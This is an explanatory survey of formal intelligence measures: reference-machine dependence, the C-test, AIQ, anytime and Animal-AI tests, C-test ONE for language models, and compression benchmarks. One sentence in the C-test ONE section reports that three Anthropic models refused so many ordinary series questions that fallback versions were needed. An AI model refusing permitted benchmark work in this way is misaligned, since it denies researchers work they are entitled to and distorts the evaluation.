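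Even the worst agent has an expected reward above zero, because some environments reward every agent. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough number makes AIXI follow the bad script for arbitrarily many turns, which brings its score on the ordinary measure arbitrarily close to the minimum.

The construction can also produce high scores. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum under a measure that uses the dogmatic weights for that agent.

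Prediction survives a bad choice of reference machine, but action does not. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can correct bad starting weights after limited losses. An agent sees only the results of the actions it took. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict binary digits, and AIXI follows a script that gets every third digit right because it expects to lose later rewards if it deviates. It earns a third of the available reward, less than it would by tossing a coin. The problem disappears if AIXI cares only about the next reward, because the expected loss of later rewards then has no effect.

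Another of their machines gives every agent the same score. Suppose that an agent has two possible actions and lives for m turns, and that every program on the machine must start with m extra bits. Each 1 among these bits switches the agent's action on the corresponding turn to the other one. All patterns of m bits have the same weight, so whatever the agent does, every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the environment.

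### How few environments decide the score

The agents in these proofs are artificial, but the choice of reference machine also affects the scores of familiar ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) restates Hibbard's 2009 theorem that, for any environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is arbitrarily close to half its expected reward in that environment. A simple way to build such a machine is to make "1" the program for the chosen environment and put twenty zeros in front of all other programs. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have a weight of less than a millionth.

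If the chosen environment is a game of chess against a strong opponent, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's informal ranking to near the top. Alexander (2019) proves in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that a single environment cannot be a sensible test, at least when agents and environments are deterministic, because for every agent, another that ignores all observations and rewards can earn exactly as much by replaying the first agent's moves.

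Alexander also raises an objection that applies to ordinary machines. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those of 100 bits or fewer. The 100-bit cutoff varies with the machine, since adding 1,000 bits to every program would push every environment past it without changing the ranking. But 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text, and few interpreters are that short. Two reasonable machines can therefore assign different complexities to every environment that matters to the score.

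Alexander instead proposes comparing agents through an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, whatever the margin. There are infinitely many voters, so counting a majority makes no sense. Alexander therefore uses an ultrafilter, a rule from mathematical logic that specifies which sets of voters win. With the right kind of ultrafilter, no finite group of environments can decide the result, so the simplest environments no longer dominate it. But the choice of ultrafilter is also arbitrary. Different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, and logicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of the kind Alexander needs. Alexander accepts this, arguing that different ultrafilters may capture different types of intelligence.

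### Keeping only what holds on every machine

Almost no two agents can be ranked if, following the practice of algorithmic information theory, one counts as more intelligent only when it scores higher on every universal machine. Suppose two agents act differently at some point that both can reach. One environment can lead them to that point and then reward only the first agent's choice, while another rewards only the second's. With a machine of Hibbard's type, either environment can decide the score, so either agent can score higher.

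Leike and Hutter use environments of this sort to prove that every agent is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents, since even an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal.

Some guarantees about agents hold on every reference machine. Leike's thesis proves one for Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then picks again. In the long run, the agent's expected reward approaches the best available from the situation it is in. A guarantee like this has two weaknesses as a measure of intelligence. An agent either has it or doesn't, so it can't measure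 degrees of intelligence. Leike and Hutter also point out that an agent can satisfy this sort of guarantee by walking into a trap, because once no action makes any difference, every action is the best one available.

### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter defend their definition by arguing that the choice of machine has little effect on how the simple agents they compared are ranked, provided the machine is natural. This is plausible, since an agent that learns from rewards should beat a random agent on any machine that nobody has rigged. But the argument needs a definition of "natural" that doesn't rest on someone's judgement. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, called finding one the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

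Hibbard repeats a suggestion from Legg and Hutter to choose the universal machine with the fewest internal states. This would exclude machines with a million coin tosses built in. However, a universal machine needs fewer states if it can use more symbols, and two states are enough with sufficiently many symbols, so someone still has to decide what to count.

Another idea is to require short interpreters, so that a machine qualifies only if it and an agreed machine can each run the other's programs with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter calculated limits on these lengths for their own bad machines. The machine that makes all agents equal has no program shorter than m bits, where m grows with the agent's lifetime, so the requirement would exclude it for any long-lived agent. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude because, in the 0.01 example, it can run ordinary programs with only about seven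 extra bits. An interpreter for it on the agreed machine has to describe the script, but "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. The requirement therefore rules out elaborate biases but may let simple ones through. It also depends on first choosing the agreed machine, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge.

Legg and Veness accept that no canonical reference machine exists for practical tests. They expect the choice to matter more for limited agents, which include every agent anyone can test, than for very powerful agents that are allowed to practise on sample environments first.

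### Müller's random walk

Legg and Hutter also pointed to attempts to identify the simplest universal machines mathematically, citing Müller's work. Müller starts from an asymmetry in the coin-toss example. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally the ones that are hard to imitate.

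To turn this into a measurement, Müller feeds random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine processes the remaining input as a possibly different machine would, so the random bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be weights that nobody had chosen, and the rigged machine's share would be tiny.

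Müller proved that the walk does not settle. In one endless chain of universal machines, the walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that enters the chain has at least that chance of never coming back.

The walk does settle on some restricted collections of machines, and these yield well-behaved weights. But for every such collection, one can relabel the outputs of all its machines in the same way and get another collection that works just as well. Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. To measure the complexity of the gas's state, someone has to write the state as a string, and could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Neither order is more correct, but they can give different complexities.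 Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity. The theorems cover only the random walk, so the general conclusion is unproven, though the argument for it is persuasive. It also applies directly to intelligence tests, where someone has to decide how to encode what the agent observes.

Averaging over machines does not remove this dependence either, unless something fixes the weights. Young (2026) shows in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that any average of the predictions of all universal machines, with weights that a program can approximate from below, is identical to the predictions of some single universal machine. Choosing the weights is therefore another way of choosing a machine.

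Young's averages do have the useful property that they can learn from data. Machines that predict the data well gain weight, and as the data grow, the average error per item approaches that of the process that produced them. One could choose a reference machine for an intelligence test by training such an average on data about the world. This would resemble Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring complexity relative to Wikipedia, and would share the drawback that someone has to choose the data.

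### Symmetric weighting

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, more modestly try to remove one specific bias at a time. They allow negative rewards, so that every environment has a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. Then they change the programming language so that every program begins with a keyword, POS or NEG, that sets whether to reverse the rewards. An environment and its mirror image then have programs of equal length, and so equal weight. They prove that any universal machine can be converted in this way, given a suitable encoding of the observations and rewards.

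On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, because its score in each environment cancels its score in the mirror image. This excludes some of the absurd results. The agent that does nothing, which a dogmatic machine can place near the top, always scores zero. So does Deep Blue, even if chess has most of the weight, because it would also play to win in the version of chess where winning is punished. An agent that learned over several games which version it was playing would score higher.

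The same trick works for other arbitrary labels, such as which of two buttons counts as "left", so it solves Müller's relabelling problem when there are finitely many labels. It cannot be extended to every relabelling of all possible strings, because infinitely many strings cannot all have equal weights.

Symmetry provides a meaningful zero but does not determine the order of agents that respond to rewards. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which one environment and its mirror image dominate the score, so a version of Hibbard's objection still applies.

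They also suggest that the dependence on the machine "could be considered a feature". There may be many kinds of intelligence, and a tester interested in chess could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This is a sensible use of the formula, and the scores would still not refer to human performance. But whoever picks the machine would decide which abilities count, as psychologists do when they write an IQ test.

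## Early working tests on artificial agents and people

A working test needs a reference machine, and this choice affects the results. It also needs a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed, and a set of tasks small enough for a subject to finish. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado were the first to meet these requirements, with their 1998 C-test. Later designers built tests in which the subject acts and collects rewards.

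### The C-test

The reference machine of the C-test is a small programming language with three registers, each of which holds one letter. The alphabet wraps around, so the letter after z is a. The designers searched through short programs in this language and gave each series a difficulty equal to Levin's Kt:

Kt(x) = min [ length(p) + log₂ time(p) ]

Here p is any program that prints the series x, and time(p) is the number of steps it takes. The difficulty of x is the lowest value of the formula among all such programs. A 10-bit program that runs for 16 steps gives 10 + log₂ 16 = 14. The formula reflects how much work it takes to find the program. Levin had described a search that runs all programs in parallel, giving shorter ones more time, and finds p within about 2^length(p) · time(p) steps. That is 16,384 steps in the example, or 2¹⁴. Each extra point of difficulty therefore doubles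 the number of steps in the search.

The designers required that one explanation of a series be clearly simpler than its rivals, a rule they called unquestionability. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives two examples. The series a, b, c, a passes at a low difficulty because every short program that prints it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two rules of similar length fit it. "The nth letter n times" predicts another c, while "one a, then each letter twice" predicts d, so a sixth letter would rule out one of them.

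Legg and Veness point out that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs, so the method cannot handle much longer programs.

A subject's score adds up the share of correct answers at each difficulty h, multiplied by a power of h:

I(π) = Σ h^e · HitRatio(π, h)

The tester chooses the exponent e. Suppose one person gets everything right from difficulty 7 to 10 and nothing above that, while another gets half right at every level from 7 to 14. If e = 0, all levels count equally and both people score 4. If e = 1, harder levels count more, so the first person scores 34 and the second 42.

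Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, reports that the results with people were preliminary but fitted the theory. People's success rate fell as the difficulty rose, and those who did well on the C-test tended to do well on IQ tests too. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes the stronger claim that the two sets of scores are closely related. The fall in success rate is the more interesting finding, because the difficulties came from a search through programs and might have had nothing to do with what people find hard. The link with IQ comes only from people and is weak evidence about machines, because a machine can do well on IQ tests without having general ability, as Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program showed.

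Legg and Hutter knew of no formal definition of intelligence other than the C-test's that had produced a usable test by 2007. They also reported the main criticism of the C-test, that its questions are passive. A series of letters doesn't react to the subject, so the subject never has to try something to see what happens. Legg and Veness therefore think the C-test is not a complete test of intelligence.

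Hernández-Orallo doesn't think universal intelligence is the natural way to add interaction to the C-test. In the C-test, the program behind a series is both the problem and the solution, so its length is a fair measure of difficulty. But a complicated environment can be easy, so Hernández-Orallo would measure an environment's difficulty by the complexity of the simplest strategy that gets an acceptable result. Universal intelligence also gives the most weight to the simplest environments, whereas most testers would want hard problems to count for at least as much as easy ones.

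### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness kept the formula for universal intelligence, including the greater weight it gives to simple environments, and estimated its value by sampling. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) uses environments written in BF, a programming language with eight commands. The commands move a pointer left or right along a tape of numbers, raise or lower the number under the pointer, read an input, write an output, and open or close a loop. The test has four steps.

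1. A random generator writes a BF program symbol by symbol until it produces an end marker. Short programs turn up more often, in the proportions that the formula requires, so nobody has to calculate how complex any environment is.
2. The program then acts as the environment. On each turn it reads the agent's actions and writes two numbers. The first becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the second is the observation.
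3. The agent interacts with the environment for a fixed number of turns, and the tester records its reward.
4. The tester repeats this with thousands of programs and averages the results.

The program `,..`, for instance, reads the agent's last action and writes it twice. If the agent has five actions, numbered 0 to 4, action 4 always earns +100 and action 0 always −100. The agent has to find this out by trying them.

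Some random programs run forever, so Legg and Veness discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps on a turn. About 90% stayed within the limit. They also ran every program a second time with the sign of every reward flipped, so that an agent acting at random gets an AIQ of zero. Alexander and Hutter later built the same symmetry into the theory. Legg and Veness weighted rewards equally on every turn, because discounting would have given the least weight to the late turns, when an agent has learned the most.

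Six agents took the test. From the lowest score to the highest, they were:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also credits earlier actions for a reward |
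| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | An approximation of AIXI, which learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures |

This was the order in runs of 100,000 turns, as Legg and Veness expected. In shorter runs, all the agents scored lower. MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the other agents stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI scored higher when it ran more simulations before each move. Letting it build a larger model seemed to help only up to a certain size, although longer runs might have changed that.

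Legg and Veness repeated the test with variants of BF to see how much the result depended on the machine. They used tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, gave the observation more cells, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, and raised the limit on computing time. The pattern of results stayed the same each time, which shows that the ranking does not depend on small details. But every variant was still BF, and the machines that Hibbard and others used in their objections are far stranger. Legg and Veness concede that they have a single data point. They take some comfort in BF being the first and only machine they tried, since this means they did not pick it for its results.

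Almost 40% of the sampled environment programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had twenty or more, so the simplest environments had less influence than might be expected. Legg and Veness inspected some of the programs and found that those with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, while many with around thirty seemed incomprehensible. They tested only artificial agents, and they checked the ranking only against their own expectation of which agent was cleverer.

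### A test that adapts to the subject

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a more ambitious design, the anytime test, in *Measuring universal intelligence*. It would suit subjects of any speed or intelligence. The tester could stop it at any moment and get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run.

Insa Cabrera (2011) explains in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, that sampling by simplicity doesn't suit such a test. An environment with a complexity of 1 bit would come up half the time, so a short test would keep presenting the same few trivial tasks. High complexity also doesn't guarantee a hard task. For example, an environment with two actions might be very simple unless the subject performs one particular sequence of ten actions, which opens up a complicated region.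 The environment's program is long, but a subject that starts with ten random actions has only one chance in 1,024 of ever seeing that region.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list four ways in which the anytime test differs from universal intelligence. The designers choose a class of environments that can tell subjects apart. The test begins with very simple environments and adjusts their complexity to the subject's performance. It also adjusts the speed of interaction. The final score depends on how far the subject gets in complexity and speed, and is not an average over all environments. The adaptive tests that psychologists already use with people estimate the difficulty of a question from other people's answers, whereas the anytime test calculates difficulty.

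### People and Q-learning on the same tasks

The anYnt project, short for Anytime Universal Intelligence, built a prototype to try out the environments. Each one is a small set of cells with connections between them. Two objects, Good and Evil, move around the cells in the same repeating pattern. The subject earns a positive reward for sharing a cell with Good and a negative one for sharing a cell with Evil. Rewards range from −1 to 1. Because Good and Evil behave alike, a subject that moves at random has an expected score of zero. To do well, the subject has to work out where Good will go next.

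Insa Cabrera first tested only programs, starting with a single environment of eight cells and 10,000 turns. A simple rule, "move to Good if it is within reach", scored about 0.5. Q-learning improved slowly and ended at around 0.625. An "oracle" that could see the next moves of Good and Evil reached about 0.83. Over 300 random environments, Q-learning did worse as complexity rose, while complexity hardly affected the random agent, the simple rule or the oracle. The measure of complexity was crude, based on the length of the environment's description after ordinary file compression.

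Insa Cabrera then gave the same tasks to Q-learning and to 20 people from a university department, including doctoral students and professors. Each person did seven exercises, ranging from 3 cells and 20 turns to 9 cells and 80 turns, for a total of 350 turns in about 20 minutes. Q-learning did exactly the same exercises separately.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
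| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). People and Q-learning both did worse in more complex environments, as the theory predicts, so the complexity measure reflected difficulty to some extent for both. The relationship was weaker for people, and was statistically significant at only two of the seven environment sizes, compared with all seven for Q-learning.

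Insa Cabrera assumes that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning, a 1989 algorithm that fills in a table of values. On this view, a test that gives the two similar scores is flawed, just as IQ tests were when the Perl program passed them. Insa Cabrera concludes that a test that works for people and for machines separately may still fail to place them on one scale.

### Why the prototype did not separate them

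Unlike the anytime test, the prototype had seven exercises that were the same size for everyone, regardless of performance, so strong subjects had no chance to go further. Some evidence supports several other explanations, but one experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

The interface probably held people back. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given the answer away. They were told to collect positive rewards but not where these came from. In a questionnaire afterwards, most said they had not understood the exercises until about halfway through and had found the colours of the cells distracting. Anyone who had understood from the start could have followed Good, a strategy that scored about 0.5 in the single environment of the earlier trial. People's average of 0.237 may therefore partly measure how long they took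 to discover the task. But discovering the task is also part of what such a test is supposed to measure, and Q-learning received no explanation either.

Doctors believed that Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until someone realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo use her case to show how much the wrong interface can hide a person's abilities. They conclude that a universal test should try many interfaces and speeds and take the subject's best result. By that rule, the score of 0.237 is only a lower limit, since the 20 people used a single interface.

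Prior knowledge is harder to assess. The designers wanted tasks for which nobody had useful prior knowledge, which removes one of people's main advantages. But Q-learning had received some help. Insa Cabrera had tried 400 combinations of its two settings, with 1,000 sessions each, on environments of the same type. The program also received the state of the game as a code that listed which object was in which cell, whereas people had to read it off the screen. The code did not reveal which object was Good, though, and Q-learning learns slowly even with the best settings. Each action starts with a value of 2, and rewards run from 0 to 2. The highest reward raises an action's value to 2.035, and the lowest reduces it to 1.935.

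People may have had an advantage of their own, because they remembered earlier exercises while Q-learning started afresh each time. The same rule governed all seven exercises, so what a person learned in one should have helped in the next.

Legg and Veness suspect that the tasks suited the algorithm, because algorithms are good at detecting simple random patterns compared with people. Insa Cabrera thinks the problem was how the environments were chosen. Favouring short programs makes it practically impossible for a test to include anything that requires social skill or builds on earlier knowledge, which is where human intelligence would show. Good and Evil did not react to the subject. An experiment with all four programs in the same environment gives this idea some support. Q-learning did worse because every extra agent made its table larger, while the simple rule and the oracle were unaffected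 by the other agents. No people took part, so it is not known whether they would have coped better.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that the prototype had no noise and that its patterns were of low complexity. They argue that the result shows the prototype doesn't measure intelligence properly, but doesn't count against universal tests, since the same test ran on both people and artificial agents. This reading is reasonable, but it assumes we already know that people should have scored higher. If the designers keep changing the environments until people do, human scores will have helped to set the scale after all.

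### Universal psychometrics and tasks from animal research

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues made this work part of a broader programme called universal psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities in any kind of subject, including people, other animals, plants, machines, groups, and combinations such as a person with an internet connection. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) argue that every test in practical use either lacks a mathematical foundation or cannot be applied to every kind of system, and that most have both faults. Hernández-Orallo also separates tests of a task from tests of an ability. A chess program can be judged by how well it plays chess, but a system that is supposed to handle new problems needs a test of its ability to learn.

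Comparative psychology, the study of behaviour across species, has more experience than AI research in testing different kinds of subjects. Its experimenters use food as a reward and design a different set-up for each species. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that the link between such a test and the ability it is meant to measure is usually empirical, with no theory from which to derive the test.

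The Animal-AI Environment, first released in 2019, turns these experiments into a video game. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2023) describes a walled arena 40 units wide in which the agent is a ball one unit across. The agent can go forwards or backwards, turn, do both at once, or do nothing. Touching a green ball brings a reward, and touching a red zone ends the attempt with a penalty. The main collection of 900 tasks tests spatial reasoning, working memory, a sense of number and tool use. In one type of task, the agent cannot move while a reward drops out of sight behind a wall, and then has to find it. Psychologists have given versions of this task to infants, several species of primate and four species of parrot to test whether they understand that a hidden object still exists.

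These tasks do not rely on language or schooling, and nobody needs human scores to define them, but they are far from neutral. Psychologists chose them for what they reveal about animals that move, see and look for food. The arena has gravity, friction and solid walls, so a subject that already knows about physical objects has an advantage it would not have in a random BF program. The reward shrinks with every step to imitate the hunger of a food-deprived laboratory animal. No formula sets a task's difficulty, and the researcher decides what counts as a pass.

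Legg and Veness had considered something similar when they chose BF. A reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would make the test a simulation of the real world, where likely problems would carry the most weight. They thought this would be a better guide to practical performance, but much harder to build. Animal-AI has the physics without the mathematical weighting. An agent's failures on it are easy to interpret. An agent that finds a visible reward but ignores one that has rolled behind a wall has a specific weakness, whereas a tester cannot tell from a low AIQ what the agent is bad at.

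People play the game with a keyboard, while a program receives images or simplified distance measurements. According to Voudouris and colleagues, other researchers have used the game to compare people with reinforcement-learning systems and with multimodal language models, which process images as well as text.

### A C-test for language models

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published a new version of the C-test, called C-test ONE, and gave it to twelve language models. The reference machine is a small language model, and a "program" is an instruction in ordinary English such as "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months". The length of an instruction depends on the probabilities that the reference model gives its words. A word with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10. As in Levin's formula, the difficulty also includes the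 logarithm of the running time, which here is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produces.

The reference model is given the series, so the instruction only has to supply the missing information. If the model continues 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without help, the instruction adds nothing to the difficulty, which then depends only on the running time. A series such as H, H, L, B, B, C may need a hint like "chemical elements", since these are the first letters of their symbols.

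Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invented the rules, checked that each produced the same series every time, and looked for rival rules. The reference model then had to continue the series correctly with a hint. A weak model can certify questions that stronger ones fail because following a hint is much easier than finding the rule. Of 151 candidate questions, 107 produced a consistent series. With the reference model Qwen3-14B, 71 of those had no serious rival rule and 51 passed the final check. The models taking the test saw the series without a hint and had to get all of the next five terms right.

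Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The test measures a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. This agreed fairly well (0.76) with an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates for ten of the twelve models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an estimated success rate that dropped below one third at a difficulty of 190 bits. The hardest question was at 380 bits, so the scale extends well beyond this model's ability, though it has few questions in that upper range.

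Hernández-Orallo also checked the effect of the reference machine more thoroughly than Legg and Veness had managed, by repeating the whole calculation with two other models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. When models are ranked by the difficulty at which their success drops below one third, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first and Claude Opus 5 second with all three reference models, and the two smallest models are always at the bottom. The middle of the ranking is less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Qwen3-14B and behind it with the other two. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 190 bits with Qwen3-14B, 178 with Phi-4 and 283 with Qwen3-8B, although the hardest question that Qwen3-8B could certify is at 190. All three reference models learned from human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a very different kind of machine would do.

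C-test ONE implements Legg and Hutter's suggestion to measure complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia. Hernández-Orallo deliberately fixes the reference machine to human culture, which makes "the kings and queens of England" a short program and the series William I, William II, Henry I easy. The difficulty of a question still does not depend on how many people can answer it. But he acknowledges that the questions are in English and dominated by Western culture, so a model that learned mostly from other material would start at a disadvantage.

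The test also keeps two weaknesses of the original. It consists only of series, so it does not require exploration, and a question counts as unquestionable if Gemini found no good rival rule, which does not prove that none exists. Three of Anthropic's models refused so many questions that Hernández-Orallo had to use versions with a fallback. No people took the test, so it provides no new evidence on whether a scale built from program lengths can rank people and machines together.

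## Compression tests for language models

C-test ONE grades each question by the length of a program, but the model only has to continue the series. In a compression test, the model has to write the program. The score is the program's length, and anyone can check an answer by running it, so the test needs neither human answers nor a human sample. In theory, such tests also suit language models because developers train them to predict the next token, and a system that predicts data well can also compress it.

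### Compression and prediction

Suppose a text contains only the letters x and y, and a predictor always gives x a probability of 75% and y 25%. Arithmetic coding is the standard way to turn such predictions into a compressed file. It arranges all possible texts in alphabetical order along a line from 0 to 1 and gives each a stretch as long as its probability. The code for a text is a string of binary digits that picks out part of its stretch. For example, 101 stands for all numbers from 0.625 to 0.75.

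| Text | Probability | Stretch of the line | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0.5625 | 0 to 0.5625 | 0 |
| xy | 0.1875 | 0.5625 to 0.75 | 101 |
| yx | 0.1875 | 0.75 to 0.9375 | 110 |
| yy | 0.0625 | 0.9375 to 1 | 1111 |

If the predictor is right about the probabilities, the average code is 1.94 bits long, slightly less than the 2 bits two letters would otherwise need. Better predictions save more bits. A token that the predictor gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits and one with a probability of 97% takes 0.04. The total number of bits is the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model.

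One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by feeding random digits to its decompressor and seeing which texts come out. With the codes in the table, eight of the sixteen possible strings of four digits begin with 0 and decode to xx. The strings 1000, 1001 and 1110 match no code, so each goes to the next text in alphabetical order. The four texts then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The first letter is therefore x with probability 3/4, and a second x follows it with probability 2/3, close to the original 3/4. Texts with shorter codes are more likely, just as outputs of shorter programs are more likely in algorithmic probability.

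Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that this equivalence holds for monotone compressors, whose codes are in the same alphabetical order as the texts. A predictor can be turned into a monotone compressor that is at most 2 bits per text further from the theoretical minimum, and a monotone compressor can be turned into a predictor that is no further from it. The order matters because there are too many random strings to try them all when texts are long. If the codes keep the order, the strings that decode to texts with the same beginning are all next to each other, so a quick search can find the first and last of them.

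The equivalence probably fails for other compressors. For example, a file might consist of a million digits from a cryptographic generator, followed by the short key that produced them. A compressor can read the whole file and store only the key. A predictor has to predict the digits before it reaches the key, and if the generator is secure, it can do no better than guess. Mazor and colleagues proved that such gaps between compression and prediction exist if there are one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Most cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

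A language model's loss therefore measures how well it compresses a sequence while reading from left to right. Finding a short program for the whole sequence is a different task, and a model could be good at only one of them. Experiments that Mazor and colleagues cite found that models with a lower loss tend to score higher on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. But a larger model with more training data would probably do better on both, so the correlation doesn't show that compression makes a model capable.

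### Scoring a program

In a program-writing test, the tester shows a model a sequence and asks for the shortest program that outputs it. The tester then runs the program. If the output matches the sequence exactly, the compression rate is the length of the program divided by the length of the sequence, and a rate below 1 means the program is shorter than the sequence.

A model can find the same pattern in two strings and get very different compression rates, because the rate also depends on the length of the string. The Python program `print('01'*32)`, which prints 32 copies of 01, has 14 characters. At 8 bits each, it uses 112 bits to produce 64 binary digits. Its compression rate is 1.75, so sending the digits themselves would take fewer bits. With 1,000 copies, the program needs only two more characters and uses 128 bits to produce 2,000 digits, a rate of 0.064.

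No Python program could have compressed the shorter sequence, because an empty `print()` already takes 56 bits, and adding even one character would make the program 64 bits, as long as the sequence. So a perfectly regular sequence of 64 digits and a random one both fail to compress. The result also depends on the reference machine. In a language that automatically displayed the result of every line, `'01'*32` would be a complete 56-bit program, and the sequence would compress.

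For short sequences, copying can be the best answer. `print(2,4,6,8)` has 14 characters, while `print(*range(2,9,2))`, which expresses the rule, has 20. The version with the rule is shorter only when the sequence has at least seven terms. A model that just prints a short sequence may have missed the pattern, or it may have correctly followed the instruction to write the shortest program.

### The KoLMogorov Test

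Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) turned this procedure into a benchmark in *The Kolmogorov Test*. They argue that it suits models better than ordinary exams do because the supply of data is endless, a wrong program can't pass, and training data is unlikely to contain many sequences paired with their programs. They add that models trained on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning might still succeed by memorising.

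Yoran and colleagues tested language models on five sets of natural data and one set of artificial data, each about a megabyte. The natural data comprised Wikipedia text, human DNA, and recorded speech in three formats (16-bit audio, 8-bit audio, and MFCC, a summary of the sound's main features). They wrote the natural data as lists of numbers and cut it into sequences of 128 bytes. For the artificial data, they designed a small programming language whose commands create, change and join simple sequences. They then ran random programs in this language, which produced sequences averaging 76 bytes.

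A sequence of 74 numbers, or 592 bits, shows what researchers hoped a model would do. It starts with 22 arbitrary numbers, continues with runs that rise by 3, by 1 and by 5, and ends by repeating seven earlier numbers. GZIP, a common compression program that looks for repeated strings and frequent characters, does not shorten it. Arithmetic coding with a language model's predictions takes 416 bits. The model predicts the steady runs well, but the first number after a run changes needs about 11 bits because the model gave it a probability of only 0.0005. A program that generates the sequence takes 320 bits, of which 181 store the arbitrary numbers.

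Yoran and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama-3.1 models for the shortest Python program that outputs a given sequence, and counted any program that ran for more than five seconds as a failure. The table gives results for sequences of up to 128 bytes.

| Data | Correct programs, Llama-3.1-405B | Correct programs, GPT-4o | Length of GPT-4o's correct programs relative to GZIP | Compression rate, GZIP | Compression rate, language model's predictions |
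|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit audio | 35.6% | 69.5% | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| 8-bit audio | 15.0% | 36.4% | 1.43 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| MFCC audio | 29.6% | 83.8% | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| DNA | 24.8% | 50.3% | 1.73 | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| Text | 6.5% | 54.2% | 1.94 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Artificial | 33.3% | 44.7% | 1.65 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o was the best of the four models, but on average even its correct programs were longer than the GZIP files for every kind of data. The accuracy figures also overstate how many patterns the models found, because always copying the input would give 100% accuracy. When Yoran and colleagues inspected 25 correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B for each kind of data, more than 95% of those for natural data just repeated the input. On the artificial data, where every sequence had a pattern, only 20% of the correct programs did so.

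Most failures were programs that did not do what the model had intended, for example because they repeated a number the wrong number of times. In more than 30% of failures on natural data, the model made a mistake while trying to copy the sequence. Asking the models to reason first made little difference. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason first, averaged 57.2% correct, compared with 56.5% for GPT-4o. o1-mini's programs crashed or ran out of time more often, but gave the right output more often when they ran.

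All of these models date from 2024. Models now write much better code, and a model that could run its program before submitting it would catch a wrong number of repeats. The test is out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but its results on training and length are still relevant to designing such tests.

**Training.** Yoran and colleagues trained two models, SeqCoder-1.5B and SeqCoder-8B, on up to a million artificial sequences paired with the programs that generated them. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new artificial sequences. Its compression rate was 0.38, better than GZIP's 0.59, even when GZIP could compress the whole megabyte at once. Compression with the language model's predictions reached 0.45, not counting the model's weights, which are needed to decompress the file. On the natural sequences of 128 bytes, both SeqCoder models wrote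 correct programs for at most 0.1%.

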